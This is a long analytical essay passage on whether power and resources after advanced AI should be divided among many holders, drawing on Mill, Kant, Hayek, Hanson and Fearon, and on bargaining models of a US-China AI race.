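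Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A randomly chosen sole ruler would achieve 0.01 percent of the possible value on average. With 1,000 randomly chosen power holders, the average rises to 9 percent, and with 10,000 it reaches 43 percent. It can't exceed 50 percent, because rivals take the other half. The true rates are very uncertain. Forethought's estimate for bodhisattvas ranges from one person in four to one in a million, so the benefits might keep growing until there are about a million power holders. If more than a tenth of people are rivals, a few bodhisattvas achieve little, and more of the gain would have to come from jointly funding projects that everyone values slightly.

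Forethought also expects a variety of power holders to improve moral reflection. A dictator may be surrounded by dependants who are afraid to disagree, while tens or hundreds of independent power holders could challenge one another. With up to about 10,000, someone is more likely to develop an insight from a rare value system and persuade the rest. Secure shares should make such arguments easier, since it is safer to contradict a neighbour who cannot take your property. But secure owners could also choose to talk only to friends and flattering AIs, and the benefit depends on power holders continuing to talk to each other.

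Forethought weighs these benefits against a greater risk of conflict, more difficulty in coordinating, and the chance of including a "destroyer", someone who would ruin everything if they could, for example by setting off a physical process that destroys the universe. If one person in a million were a destroyer, a group of 10,000 power holders would have a 1 percent chance of including at least one, and a group of a million would have a 63 percent chance. Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do so much damage. Settling shares would reduce conflict, but it would not stop a destroyer who already owns the necessary equipment. A division would therefore need some rules about how owners use their shares.

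In Forethought's models, the best number of power holders is between about 10,000 and a million. Forethought's overall guess is higher, partly because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad character of many who seize it. The models also assume that power holders differ as much as randomly chosen people do. But members of a small group that seized power together, perhaps with the help of AI, would probably be colleagues with similar views, so ten of them would be a much worse hedge than ten strangers.

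### Experiments of living

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to try "different experiments of living". He thought that because people are fallible and most of their truths are half-truths, the worth of a way of life had to be proved in practice by those who chose to try it. He expected few of these experiments to improve on established custom, but he thought those few were the source of all progress and that nobody could identify them in advance.

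An experiment can benefit other people only if they notice it. Mill wrote that meeting someone different draws our attention to our own faults and the other person's strengths, and may suggest a combination better than either. He thought that people of genius could claim only "freedom to point out the way", and that the power to force others to follow it would corrupt even them and be incompatible with everyone else's development.

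Mill applied the same idea to whole nations. He attributed Europe's progress to the variety of paths its peoples had taken. Each would gladly have made the others follow its own path, but their attempts to hold each other back rarely succeeded for long, and in time each accepted the good things the others had to offer. In this account, coercion was an obstacle that Europe was lucky to overcome. Mill's contrast with China, which he believed had stood still for thousands of years, is poor history, but his explanation of Europe's progress doesn't depend on it.

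Societies can learn from one another in this way without conquest, as long as they differ and can observe each other. Settled shares protect the differences, but they don't guarantee that anyone can observe them. A ruler with secure borders could hide a famine or prevent residents from hearing how well their neighbors live. In a later chapter of *On Liberty* (reprinted by the Modern History Sourcebook), Mill proposed that the state collect and circulate the results of many trials so that each experimenter could learn from the others. A divided world could set up a body to do the same, but owners would have to let it in.

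Mill also limited what people could experiment on. A man could risk his own welfare, but he was not free to do as he liked with his children. Mill wanted the state to control any power it let one person hold over another. In a division, this limit would apply to every owner with dependants, and those dependants would include people born on the owner's land who never chose to take part in the experiment.

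### Leaving a bad regime

Having several regimes gives people somewhere to go if their own becomes intolerable. Suppose each regime has a 50 percent chance of becoming intolerable. The chance that nobody can escape is then 50 percent under one world government, but less than one in a thousand with ten independent regimes. The real chance with ten would be higher, because the same technology or ideology could ruin many of them at once.

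The Mormons had fled mob violence in the eastern United States and settled in the desert. Mill strongly disapproved of their polygamy, but he rejected a proposal to send an expedition to end it. He thought they should be able to live under whatever laws they pleased, provided they attacked nobody and allowed "perfect freedom of departure" to anyone dissatisfied. Forethought recounts that the American government instead put intense pressure on the Mormon Church until 1890, when the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so outside pressure changed their beliefs as well as their behavior.

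Mill also mentions the Parsees, who fled Persia after the Muslim conquest and found refuge in western India on condition that they ate no beef. When Muslims later conquered the region, they let the Parsees stay on condition that they ate no pork. The Parsees could survive as a community because each ruler asked little of them. If every share had an owner who was free to refuse newcomers, refugees might find no ruler willing to admit them on any terms.

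Freedom to leave can remain when shares are fixed, because it doesn't require anyone to seize land. But fixed shares would rule out rescue by invasion. Mill opposed such invasions as long as the victims had not asked for help, which leaves open what neighbours may do when they do ask. Even then, fixed shares would prevent the neighbours from annexing the territory. Whoever guaranteed the right to leave could still escort people out, but the division would have to grant that power from the start, because a regime that wanted to keep its people in would not agree to it later.

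### Benefits in doubt

Departures also put pressure on bad rulers, who lose workers and taxpayers. But a ruler whose land nobody can take, and whose machines do all the work, might not mind if everyone left, so it is doubtful that fixed shares would preserve the discipline that rivalry imposes. They might also reduce innovation, to the extent that people invent things because they fear losing to a rival. Fixed shares would rule out one of the oldest checks on power, in which several states join together to defeat a neighbour that has grown too strong and take part of its territory. Courts, inspectors and voters can restrain the powerful without taking anyone's land, but they may be effective only when someone stronger backs them.

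## Do innovation and self-correction need rivals who can lose?

A secure division would bring peace, but many thinkers have credited rivalry with much of what humanity has achieved. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), the philosopher Immanuel Kant traced human progress to "unsocial sociability". He argued that people want company but also want everything to go their own way, so they resist one another, and this resistance overcomes their laziness. Kant thought that shepherds living in perfect harmony would be as good-natured as their sheep and would achieve hardly more, and he thanked nature for "heartless competitive vanity" and the desire to rule.

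Kant compared people to trees in a forest. Each tree tries to take light and air from the others, so they all grow tall and straight, while a tree standing alone grows crooked. In a real forest, a tree that falls behind may die in the shade. But Kant wanted people to compete within a society that sets exact limits to everyone's freedom and has irresistible power to enforce them.

No such limits existed between states, and Kant thought that war and constant preparation for it stunted human development. But he still saw some use in rivalry between states. A state would lose influence over its neighbours if it neglected learning or restricted its citizens until trade suffered, so ambitious rulers had a reason to avoid both.

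Kant once proposed to end war through a league of nations with common laws and the power to enforce them, though he admitted that humanity's vitality might "fall asleep" under it. Eleven years later, in *Perpetual Peace*, he preferred separate states, even at the risk of war, to one state that had absorbed all the others. He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He believed a good peace would rest on a balance of powers in "their most vigorous competition". He expected trade to help keep that peace, but trade may not keep rulers as alert as the fear of invasion does.

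### What a rival contributes

Suppose ten countries of equal size grow wheat. Nine of them harvest 100 sacks per field, and the tenth has found a variety that yields 150, so the average is 105. The better wheat could spread because farmers elsewhere see it and ask for seed, or because other rulers fear that a richer neighbour will overpower them and order their farmers to catch up. The country with the better wheat could also conquer one of the others and plant its wheat there, which would raise the average to 110 even if nobody else learned anything.

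Rivalry can provide information by allowing comparison, create incentives through the fear of loss, and select for what works by letting successes replace failures. Settling each power holder's share would rule out conquest, but it would affect each of these mechanisms differently.

### Discovery

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought the main purpose of competition was to produce information. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the English text of a 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) pointed out that holding a race would be absurd if everyone knew who would win. In a market, too, nobody knows in advance which goods people will want or who can make them most cheaply. Much of the relevant knowledge is a knack for spotting opportunities, which the people who have it could not write down for a planner. They can tell from prices where it is worth looking.

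This is a problem for settled shares, because competition can reveal something new only if it disappoints some people's expectations. When a better product appears, the makers of the old one lose income through no fault of their own. Hayek opposed policies that protect groups from such losses and argued that without these adjustments a society might not even maintain its current average income.

This objection would apply to a division that guaranteed each power holder a constant fraction of the world's income, but not necessarily to a division of land and materials. If a region lives by mining a metal and someone elsewhere invents a cheap substitute, the region's income might fall by 90 percent while its borders stay the same. Hayek himself thought that only private property and the rule of law could protect the few people who try new things from the pressure of the majority.

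His evidence for competition is rather loose. He acknowledged that nobody can measure how well competition works in the cases that matter, because nobody knows what there was to discover. He relied instead on the history of civilisation, which he thought showed that societies that use competition discover more. That comparison favours markets with secure property but provides little evidence about war.

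People can also combine ideas without buying or selling anything. In *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain*, Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues argue that large innovations come mostly from luck and new combinations of existing ideas, and rarely from the reasoning of a lone genius. Combining ideas requires people who know different things and are in contact with one another.

Their model describes a trade-off between depth of knowledge and ease of working together. Suppose each person can learn 12 units of knowledge and there are four fields. People who study all four equally reach only 3 units in each. Specialists reach 12 in one field, but they share no knowledge with specialists in other fields and find it hard to work with them. A larger population can support more specialisation. A small town needs a doctor who can treat almost anything, while New York has room for one who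 treats a single part of the kidney. More contact generally helps large populations, but too much makes people conform, which leaves them fewer different ideas to combine.

This process doesn't require anyone to lose. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues add that a population should keep some practices that currently do worse than others, because they may become useful when circumstances change. A contest eliminates such practices. If the most productive of the ten countries conquered another every decade and planted its own wheat there, only one variety would be left after ninety years, and a single crop disease could starve everyone.

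A contest also gives rulers a reason to keep discoveries secret, since a neighbour might use them to win. Information therefore probably spreads more easily when shares are settled, provided that rulers let people and ideas cross their borders.

### Incentives without conquest

Rulers can know that their neighbours do better and still do nothing about it. Regulators have the same difficulty with local monopolies such as hospitals and water companies, whose customers have nowhere else to go. If the regulator pays whatever the firm spends, the firm has little reason to cut costs. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed basing the price a firm receives on the costs of identical firms instead. In one version, described in *Can Yardstick Competition Reduce Waiting Times?* (Savva, Tezcan and Yildiz, 2019), the regulator pays each firm the average cost of all the others.

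Suppose hospitals A, B and C are in different towns, and each spends 100 on every patient. Then A finds a way to do the same work for 80.

| | A's cost | A is paid | B's and C's cost | B and C are paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cuts costs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only A cuts costs | 80 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| All cut costs | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If only A cuts its costs, it keeps the 20 it saves on each patient, because a hospital's own costs never affect its own payment. B and C lose 10 per patient until they follow. If cutting costs takes effort worth 15 per patient, each hospital gains 5 by doing it, whatever the others do. If the effort is worth 25, no hospital will make the cut, and none should, since it would save only 20. Once all three have cut their costs, the regulator has to add a payment for the effort, or the hospitals will lose money.

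No hospital takes another's patients or buildings, yet each has a reason to keep up with the others. This goes beyond comparison, because A's success reduces what B and C receive, but they risk only income. Medicare, the American public health insurer, uses roughly this system, paying hospitals a fixed amount per patient based on the diagnosis and the average cost of treating it across all hospitals.

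Hospitals may neglect whatever the regulator doesn't measure. Savva and colleagues show in a model that payments based only on costs make waiting times too long. They cite an official finding that American emergency patients who should have been seen in less than a minute waited 28 minutes on average. They propose comparing hospitals' waiting times as well as their costs.

Firms may also collude to keep costs high. Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, model two firms that repeatedly face this temptation, and find that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards a firm that tells the truth.

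A divided world could copy the method. Each power holder might pay 1 percent of its income into a fund, which would return more to those that had done best at preventing accidents or curing disease. But the power holders would have to agree on what to measure. That is easier for hospitals, which all treat patients, than for a monastery and a laboratory, which may share no aim beyond keeping their members alive and healthy. The risk of losing 1 percent of income might also be too small to motivate a ruler.

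Inside each share, leaders can face a much larger loss, since a leader who fails can lose office without the country losing any land. Goldstein and Salib argue that elections correct errors even if voters cannot recognise the best policy. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge. The losers accept the result because they may win next time.

James Madison, one of the framers of the American constitution, wanted officials to compete in a similar way. He wrote in *The Federalist 51* (1788) that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He wanted to give the officials of each branch of government both the legal means and a personal motive to resist encroachment by the others. This rivalry was meant to preserve an existing division of power, so a president who wins an argument with the courts does not get to take them over. Madison also saw that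 the legislature tends to dominate in a republic, so he wanted to split it into two chambers with as little connection as possible.

However, all of Madison's branches ultimately depend on the same public, and he called that dependence the primary control on government. Power holders with separate armies have no common public to answer to. A division of power also would not necessarily give every share elections or independent courts. It would protect dictatorships as well as democracies from invasion, so an incompetent dictator might feel safer than before.

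### Competing for residents

Governments that compete for residents also learn from them. The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people reveal what they want from government more reliably by moving to the town whose taxes and services suit them best than by answering questions about it.

Tiebout assumed that people can move freely, can choose among many towns and know what each one offers. He also assumed that they live on dividends, so nobody has to stay near a job. The dividend assumption was unrealistic in 1956, but it might hold in a world where machines do most of the work. Those machines would also make it less realistic to assume, as he did, that towns below their best size try to attract residents.

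Robert Nozick extended the idea to whole ways of life in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people differ too much for any one community to be best for all. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people start many communities, try them out, and leave or change the ones they dislike. A community may be very strict with its members, but a central authority stops it from conquering its neighbours or keeping people who want to leave. Nozick expected this filtering to produce better communities, because nobody could design the best ones in advance.

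Filtering is a form of selection that works within fixed borders, but it moves people more readily than resources. Suppose ten owners each hold a tenth of the world, and nine out of ten people move to the best-run share. The other nine owners still control 90 percent of the resources. Filtering has worked if all that matters is that people live well, but it has done little to change what happens to distant energy and materials, which may also matter.

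Individual ownership would close much of this gap. If people took their shares with them when they left, as Drexler's Inheritance Day would allow, a community that drove out nine-tenths of its members would lose nine-tenths of its resources, assuming equal shares. This deterrent would weaken once many people had inherited no share.

### What war did for Europe

Historians often attribute Europe's rise to its division into rival states. Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that the modern world became possible because nobody managed to rebuild the Roman Empire. By his estimate, Rome once ruled about four-fifths of Europe's population, and no later power held much more than a fifth for long. China spent much of its history under a single government. Scheidel thinks competition between states, and between rulers, churches, nobles and cities within them, encouraged innovation and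 left room for dissent. But Europe had both many states and many wars, so a comparison with China cannot show which mattered.

Joel Mokyr gives plurality most of the credit for European innovation in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, scholars across Europe exchanged books and letters in a network they called the Republic of Letters, so even a scholar from a small state could reach readers all over the continent. Mokyr calls this a market for ideas, in which thinkers competed to persuade one another. Rulers and churches often tried to suppress new ideas, but they could not coordinate, and a thinker in trouble could usually cross a border. Descartes spent most of his working life in the Dutch Republic, and Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in Paris. Thinkers needed refuge and correspondents abroad, neither of which requires states to conquer each other.

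Some of the demand for scholars came from rivalry between rulers, who wanted famous scholars at court and engineers for their fortresses, though a ruler without rivals might still have wanted the famous scholars.

Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), which is mainly about gunpowder weapons, gives war a larger role. Hoffman models war as a tournament much like the two-party contest over a prize of 100. He adds that rulers differ in how hard they find it to raise men and money, because taxpayers and nobles resist. Total military effort equals the prize divided by the sum of the two rulers' costs per unit of effort. If each unit costs each ruler 1, together they put in 50 units; if it costs each of them 2, they put in 25. Each unit gives a ruler another chance to stumble on a better weapon or tactic, so large prizes and low costs produce faster improvement.

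The record fits this fairly well. Hoffman finds that guns became cheaper relative to other goods, and that the effective firepower of a French infantryman grew by about 1.5 percent a year between 1600 and 1750. Output per worker grows at roughly that rate in a modern economy, but most economies at the time barely grew at all. He also explains why frequent war did not have the same effect everywhere. Eighteenth-century Indian rulers fought constantly but struggled to raise large sums, and China's main enemies were often nomads, against whom early guns were of little use.

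These findings show that military competition improved weapons, but not that it produced science or industry. There were some spillovers. John Wilkinson, who had patented a way to bore cannon, went on to bore accurate cylinders for James Watt's steam engines. But rulers could have paid for research directly, and in Hoffman's model the effort that produces better weapons also wastes half the prize.

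Military technology also advanced quickly between 1815 and 1914, when the European powers fought each other much less than before but kept arming. Hoffman attributes these advances partly to growing scientific knowledge. Even weapons development therefore seems not to have required actual fighting, though the fear of war may have helped.

War probably helped Europe mainly by keeping it divided. Coalitions defeated Louis XIV and Napoleon, and if their neighbours had been unable to fight, one of them might have ruled most of the continent and stopped dissenters from escaping across borders. Enforced shares of power would also prevent one ruler from taking over. We can't tell from this history how much rulers' fear of losing territory made them tolerate dissenters and reward inventors, because Europe never had a long period of many independent states without a threat of war. American states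 have had fixed borders and peace with one another since 1865, and the country has been extremely inventive, but it has faced foreign rivals for much of that time.

### Markets and the end of invention

Goldstein and Salib expect markets to keep driving innovation in the far future. Firms that innovate earn profits and firms that stagnate get replaced, an idea they trace to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. They also expect research to become easier to pay for as the population grows, because everyone can use a discovery without using it up. A billion-dollar discovery would cost a billion people a dollar each, but a trillion people only a tenth of a cent.

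Such markets depend on secure property. A company has little reason to spend ten years developing a drug if a stronger neighbour can seize its laboratory before the work is finished. Here settled shares support innovation that a contest between power holders would threaten. But settling the shares does not by itself create a market, because a power holder might run its whole share as one estate, with no independent firms to enter or fail. Power holders might also wait for one another to pay for research that would benefit them all, so they would need joint funding or patents that are valid in every share.

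One of Goldstein and Salib's arguments counts against fixed shares. MacAskill worries that people will avoid moral arguments that might change their minds. Goldstein and Salib reply that isolation puts people at a competitive disadvantage. A visionary who retreats to the desert to keep his beliefs pure may die there without passing them on, while people who debate others spread their beliefs but risk being persuaded. They suggest that open exchange should therefore win over time. But a visionary with a guaranteed share of the world's resources, and machines to work it, could stay isolated for as long as he liked.

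Innovation may also matter less in the long run. Goldstein and Salib cite research on whether good ideas are becoming harder to find, and accept that ideas might eventually run out. They also mention the opposite possibility, that learning the basic laws of a field is only the beginning. In the 1930s, mathematicians worked out what computers can and cannot do, and people have been inventing new uses for them ever since.

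If useful technology does have a limit, slower progress makes little difference over a long enough period. Suppose open rivalry would reach the limit in 500 years and a peaceful division in 1,000. If civilisation lasts a million years, the delay is 0.05 percent of that time. It would still be serious for the people who lived during the extra 500 years and died of diseases that faster research would have cured. The calculation also depends on the peaceful world continuing to progress, because if it stopped inventing things altogether, the loss would be permanent.

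The need for self-correction doesn't end once a society has invented everything. The society can still adopt cruel or foolish customs, and it needs some way to notice and abandon them.

### Cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks this problem has already begun. In a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he argues that a few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of cultures, almost one for every peasant community. These communities lived close to starvation and suffered frequent epidemics and invasions, so those that adopted too many harmful customs tended to lose out to others. Today there are only a few large cultures, and they are rich and seldom at war. They still change their values quickly, but little now removes the bad changes. Hanson calls this cultural drift, by analogy with genetic changes that spread without being useful.

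Hanson finds support in business. He says most industrial innovation comes from good companies replacing bad ones rather than from companies improving. Company cultures tend to decay, even though managers can hire and fire people and could make a fortune by stopping it. He and his host guess that attempts to rescue a failing company's culture succeed at most a third of the time. Nobody has comparable power over a civilisation's culture, or as strong a motive to repair it, so Hanson expects civilisations to do worse.

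His main example is the falling birth rate. He fears several centuries of shrinking population and little innovation, until fast-growing religious groups such as the Amish dominate the world. A group of 400,000 that doubled every twenty years would exceed eight billion in less than 300 years, though few groups keep growing that fast once they are large and their members can easily adopt their neighbours' way of life.

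A forum post, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, asks from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem. If the Amish replaced a culture that had stopped having children, selection would be working as it should. The losses Hanson warns of, such as less innovation and liberty, are losses by the standards of the culture that is dying out. The post concludes that Hanson could simply say he values this culture and does not want it to disappear.

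This objection matters for pluralism too. Selection favours whatever survives and spreads, which may have little to do with what is good. Conquest favours skill at war, and differences in birth rates favour values that encourage large families. Bostrom's scenario of an economy in which competition has eliminated consciousness would count as successful adaptation. Someone who wants to preserve several value systems because any of them might be right has reason to distrust a process that removes those with the fewest soldiers or children.

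Hanson would probably reply that a peaceful division makes drift worse. It would guarantee the resources of a handful of large cultures and remove the last serious penalty for getting things wrong. Each culture could then decay without a healthier one being able to replace it. He thinks company managers usually fail to copy what they can see their competitors do well, which suggests that watching a successful neighbour would not help a culture much.

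The reply has some merit, but it applies mostly to a division among a few large owners. A division among thousands of communities would restore much of the variety that Hanson regrets losing. People could leave failing communities and take their shares with them, and the communities that attracted them would grow. Selection among companies works in a similar way. Good firms replace bad ones by winning over customers and workers and buying the assets of bankrupt ones, and seldom by force.

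The loss of residents and trade would still correct an owner's mistakes more slowly than conquest, and it might not correct an owner who needed neither. Such an owner could stay mistaken for a very long time. Nobody knows how often that would happen, since no community has ever been both so secure and so self-sufficient. But the harm to outsiders would be limited to the resources the owner wasted, whereas in a contest a badly mistaken culture that was good at fighting could end up with everything.

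Those who draw up a division could also let owners borrow against their shares. An owner that manages badly could then lose land to its creditors, as a bankrupt company loses assets, under terms it accepted when it took the loan.

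## When would rivals prefer a division to a contest?

Power holders should usually prefer some agreed division to a war, because war is destructive and its outcome uncertain. But a division needs the consent of both sides, and a state that expected to win everything would have little reason to settle for half. The central puzzle of political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is what stops two rational governments from agreeing in advance on a settlement that would spare them both the damage of fighting.

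Fearon imagines two states, A and B, bargaining over $100. Either can choose war, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better under any split that leaves each with more than $30. If A had an 80 percent chance of winning, war would be worth $60 to A and nothing to B, and A's share could be anything between $60 and $100. In both cases the range of acceptable splits is $40 wide, the combined cost of the war. States that dislike risk will accept even less to avoid the gamble, so both would prefer some splits to war even if war cost nothing.

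### Why bargains fail

Fearon thinks rational governments may fight anyway because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a motive to mislead. If two states disputing $100 were both certain of victory, each would expect war to leave it with $80 after costs, and no split could satisfy both. Talking might not help, since each would gain by exaggerating its strength. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, so they made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at about even. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and Japan might have ruined its war plan by revealing it.

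Even states that agree about the odds can face a commitment problem, in which a deal that suits everyone now fails because one side will later gain by breaking it. Fearon describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust a truce. If, in the $100 example, whoever strikes first has an 80 percent chance of winning, a surprise attack is worth $60 to either state. Each would then need at least $60 to keep the peace, and $100 is not enough to give both that much.

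A state that is about to become much stronger creates a similar problem. Suppose A is certain to win any war fought next year. War will then be worth $80 to A, so B can expect to keep no more than $20. Fighting today, at even odds, is worth $30 to B. A can promise to take only half next year, but B knows that A will have a reason to break the promise. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war in this way. An intelligence explosion might produce a larger and faster shift than any so far, so a division would need strong enforcement.

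Some goods also seem impossible to divide. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who should take the Spanish throne. Fearon doubts that many disputes are like this, because governments can pay each other or trade one issue against another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell argues that a settlement better than war exists even for indivisible goods. The two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war, provided that the loser accepted the result. Energy and matter are much easier to divide than a throne, but a government that thinks slavery anywhere ruins the whole world can't be satisfied by a ban that covers only half of it.

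### A guaranteed share or a gamble

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) applies this reasoning to a race between the United States and China for a decisive strategic advantage. Each country starts with 10 units of resources. If they race, the winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If they make a deal, they divide the 10,000 units. Each country's utility is the logarithm of its resources, as Drexler assumed.

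If each tenfold increase counts as one point, the winner's 10,000 units are worth 4 points and the loser's one unit is worth 0. A country with probability p of winning can then expect 4p points from the race. A guaranteed holding of 10 to the power 4p units, or 10,000 to the power p, is worth the same. At even odds this is the square root of 10,000, or 100 units, so each country should accept any guaranteed amount above that. An even split would give it 5,000.

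A country that is more likely to win needs a larger share to accept a division. An even split gives each country 5,000 units, which are worth 3.7 points, so a country will accept it if 4p is no more than 3.7, where p is its chance of winning. This holds when its chance is at most about 92 percent. The same limit applies to its rival, so an even split suits both when the first country's chance is between about 8 and 92 percent.

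| A's chance of winning | Least A would accept | Least B would accept | Left over | Would both accept an even split? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | Yes |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 | Yes |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 | Yes |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,689 | No |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 | No |

Forethought assumes that the two countries agree about the odds, but an even split doesn't require this, because each government compares 5,000 units only with what it expects from the race itself. Suppose each believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning. They can't both be right, but each values the race at 1,585 guaranteed units and would rather take 5,000. In Fearon's example, two states that each believed they had an 80 percent chance of winning would each demand $60 of the $100 and end up at war. The outcomes differ because, when the value of resources is logarithmic, the prospect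 of losing nearly everything deters even an overconfident government.

The result also depends on how much the winner would leave the loser. If both countries expected this to be 1,000 units, each would accept an even split only if it put its chance of winning below about 70 percent. A leader who convincingly promised to be generous in victory would therefore make a division harder to agree on.

### If a power wants everything

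Like Drexler's argument, this one weakens if power holders are so ambitious that they value every extra unit equally. If both sides do, each expects about 5,000 units from the race at even odds, which is about what an even split offers. Together they expect 10,001 units from the race, since the loser keeps one, and 10,000 from a deal, so they gain nothing by agreeing.

Rivals do gain from a deal if the race destroys resources. Suppose fighting or sabotage leaves the winner with only 8,000 of the original 10,000 units. At even odds, each side can then expect about 4,000, and a deal saves roughly 2,000 for them to share. This is Fearon's argument again, and it is just as vulnerable to overconfidence. If each side thought it had an 80 percent chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,400 units. An even split would suit both only if neither thought its chance was above about 62 percent.

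A race might destroy far more than that. If the winner had a 50 percent chance of losing control of its AI and ending up with nothing, even a country certain to beat its rival would expect only 5,000 units. It should be indifferent between racing and taking half, provided the deal removed the danger. Very ambitious power holders may therefore agree to divide resources mainly because they fear the race itself, and only if they believe the danger is real.

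A deal is also possible if only one side dislikes risk. At even odds, an ambitious power would insist on just over 5,000 units, while a cautious one would accept anything above 100. Both could agree to give the ambitious power 7,000 or even 9,000. That would keep the peace but reward recklessness. It would also give a cautious government a reason to pretend to be reckless. If both sides pretended, they might find no terms that both could accept without at least one revealing that it was bluffing.

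Two ambitious powers might share control of a single AI instead of dividing resources. OscarD, a commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), a forum summary of the model, suggests that the United States and China jointly build a superintelligence that aims at "the good". Each presumably believes that honest moral reflection would vindicate its own values, so each might expect the AI to agree with it. Both could then prefer this plan to getting half the universe. But at least one would be disappointed, and an AI that reached a single answer might leave much less variety than a division would.

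### Why the gain shrinks with time

When the odds are even, 200 of the 10,000 units are enough to make each country as well off as the race would, leaving 9,800 to share. When one country has a 99 percent chance of winning and the other has 1 percent, only 879 units are left. Forethought uses this pattern to argue that rivals should agree early, while they are still unsure who would win.

Suppose two countries have even odds of winning today, and next year's AI systems will show that one of them has a 90 percent chance. Neither country knows which one it will be. If they wait, the amount left over will fall from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever country turns out to be favored.

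Waiting also lowers the expected amount left over when one country already leads. Suppose A has an 80 percent chance today, and next year's news is equally likely to raise this to 95 percent or lower it to 65 percent. Bad news for A would increase the amount left over from 8,409 to 9,577, but good news would reduce it to 3,689. The average is 6,633, well below today's figure. The same holds for any starting odds, because the amount left over falls faster as the odds move away from even than it rises as they move closer. The countries can't expect the news to favour a particular side, because their estimates would already reflect that.

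The leader might still want to wait. If the countries always split the amount left over equally, A would get 5,789 units today. Next year it would get 5,186 after bad news or 8,154 after good news, and it values that gamble as much as about 6,500 guaranteed units. B would get 4,814 or 1,846, which it values as much as about 2,980 guaranteed units. So A would refuse 5,789 today, but B could offer it 6,750 and keep 3,250, and both would be better off than if they waited. Forethought concludes that the weaker side can give the stronger one a larger share in return for an early agreement and still benefit.

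An early deal can also be more equal. When the odds are even, both countries would accept any split that gives each at least 1 percent. When A is 99 percent likely to win, it will insist on at least 91 percent. Owners of a shared oil field are in a similar position, because drilling may reveal whose land lies over the richest part. But a wide range of acceptable splits leaves more to haggle over, and either side might hold out for 90 percent. An equal split could help as a focal point.

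This case for early agreement is weaker when the parties don't care about risk. In Fearon's example, the gain from a deal is $40 whether A's chance of winning is 50 or 80 percent, so learning who is likely to win doesn't reduce it. Delay may even help when both states are overconfident. If each expects to win with probability 0.8, each wants at least $60 and they can't agree today. If next year's evidence convinces both that A really does have an 80 percent chance, A will still want $60 but B will settle for almost nothing. Early agreement therefore suits cautious rivals, while ambitious and overconfident ones might agree only after some of the uncertainty has gone. Another reason to wait is that the parties may learn what resources are good for.

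### More rivals and different motives

The model has only two parties, and adding more makes even cautious ones harder to satisfy. With ten parties, an equal share would be 1,000 units, and a party would refuse it if it thought its chance of winning everything was above 75 percent. With a hundred parties, that threshold would fall to 50 percent.

Alliances are a more serious difficulty. Suppose A, B and C are equally strong, and any two can overpower the third. They might agree to split the resources equally, but A and B could do better by excluding C and taking 5,000 units each. C could then offer B 6,000 to change sides and keep 4,000 for itself, and A would then have reason to offer B even more. Whatever the division, some pair could gain by abandoning it. A lasting agreement would need a rule against excluding anyone, and the parties would have to enforce it even when a majority would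 profit from breaking it. Countries outside a deal between the United States and China would have particular reason to worry, since the two could divide everything between themselves.

The parties may also disagree about whether anyone will win. A forum post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, questions whether China expects to lose a race. American AI models were perhaps eight months ahead in mid-2026, but China led in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies. Suppose Chinese leaders saw a 60 percent chance that neither side would win and each would keep 5,000 units, a 20 percent chance of victory and a 20 percent chance of defeat. The race would then be worth about 1,050 guaranteed units to them, ten times as much as if one side were certain to win and the odds were even. They should still accept a guaranteed 5,000, but the more likely a stalemate seems, the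 less willing they would be to accept conditions such as foreign inspectors in their data centres.

Fearon and Forethought both treat each state as a single decision-maker. Fearon notes that leaders who start a war may enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He considers this very important in practice but leaves it out of his analysis. A ruler who expected to fall from power after a compromise might prefer a gamble that was terrible for the country.

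Other leaders may want a deal but be unable to deliver it. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that an American president shares power with Congress and the courts, and that private companies own the laboratories and data centres. Treaties also need the Senate's consent. An agreement would therefore have to suit many people besides the two leaders who signed it, including company executives who might hope to win the race themselves.

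Concern for rank could reduce rivals' willingness to divide even more. The model assumes that a government wants resources for what it can do with them and doesn't mind if a rival has more. Suppose instead that it dislikes a tenfold increase in its rival's holdings half as much as it values a tenfold increase in its own. It would then accept an even split only if its chance of winning were below about 64 percent, instead of 92 percent. If it disliked the rival's increase as much as it valued its own, it would refuse whenever it thought it was more likely to win than lose. Two governments that each thought they had an 80 percent chance of winning would accept an even split if they cared only about their own holdings, but both would refuse if they disliked their rival's gains to either degree.

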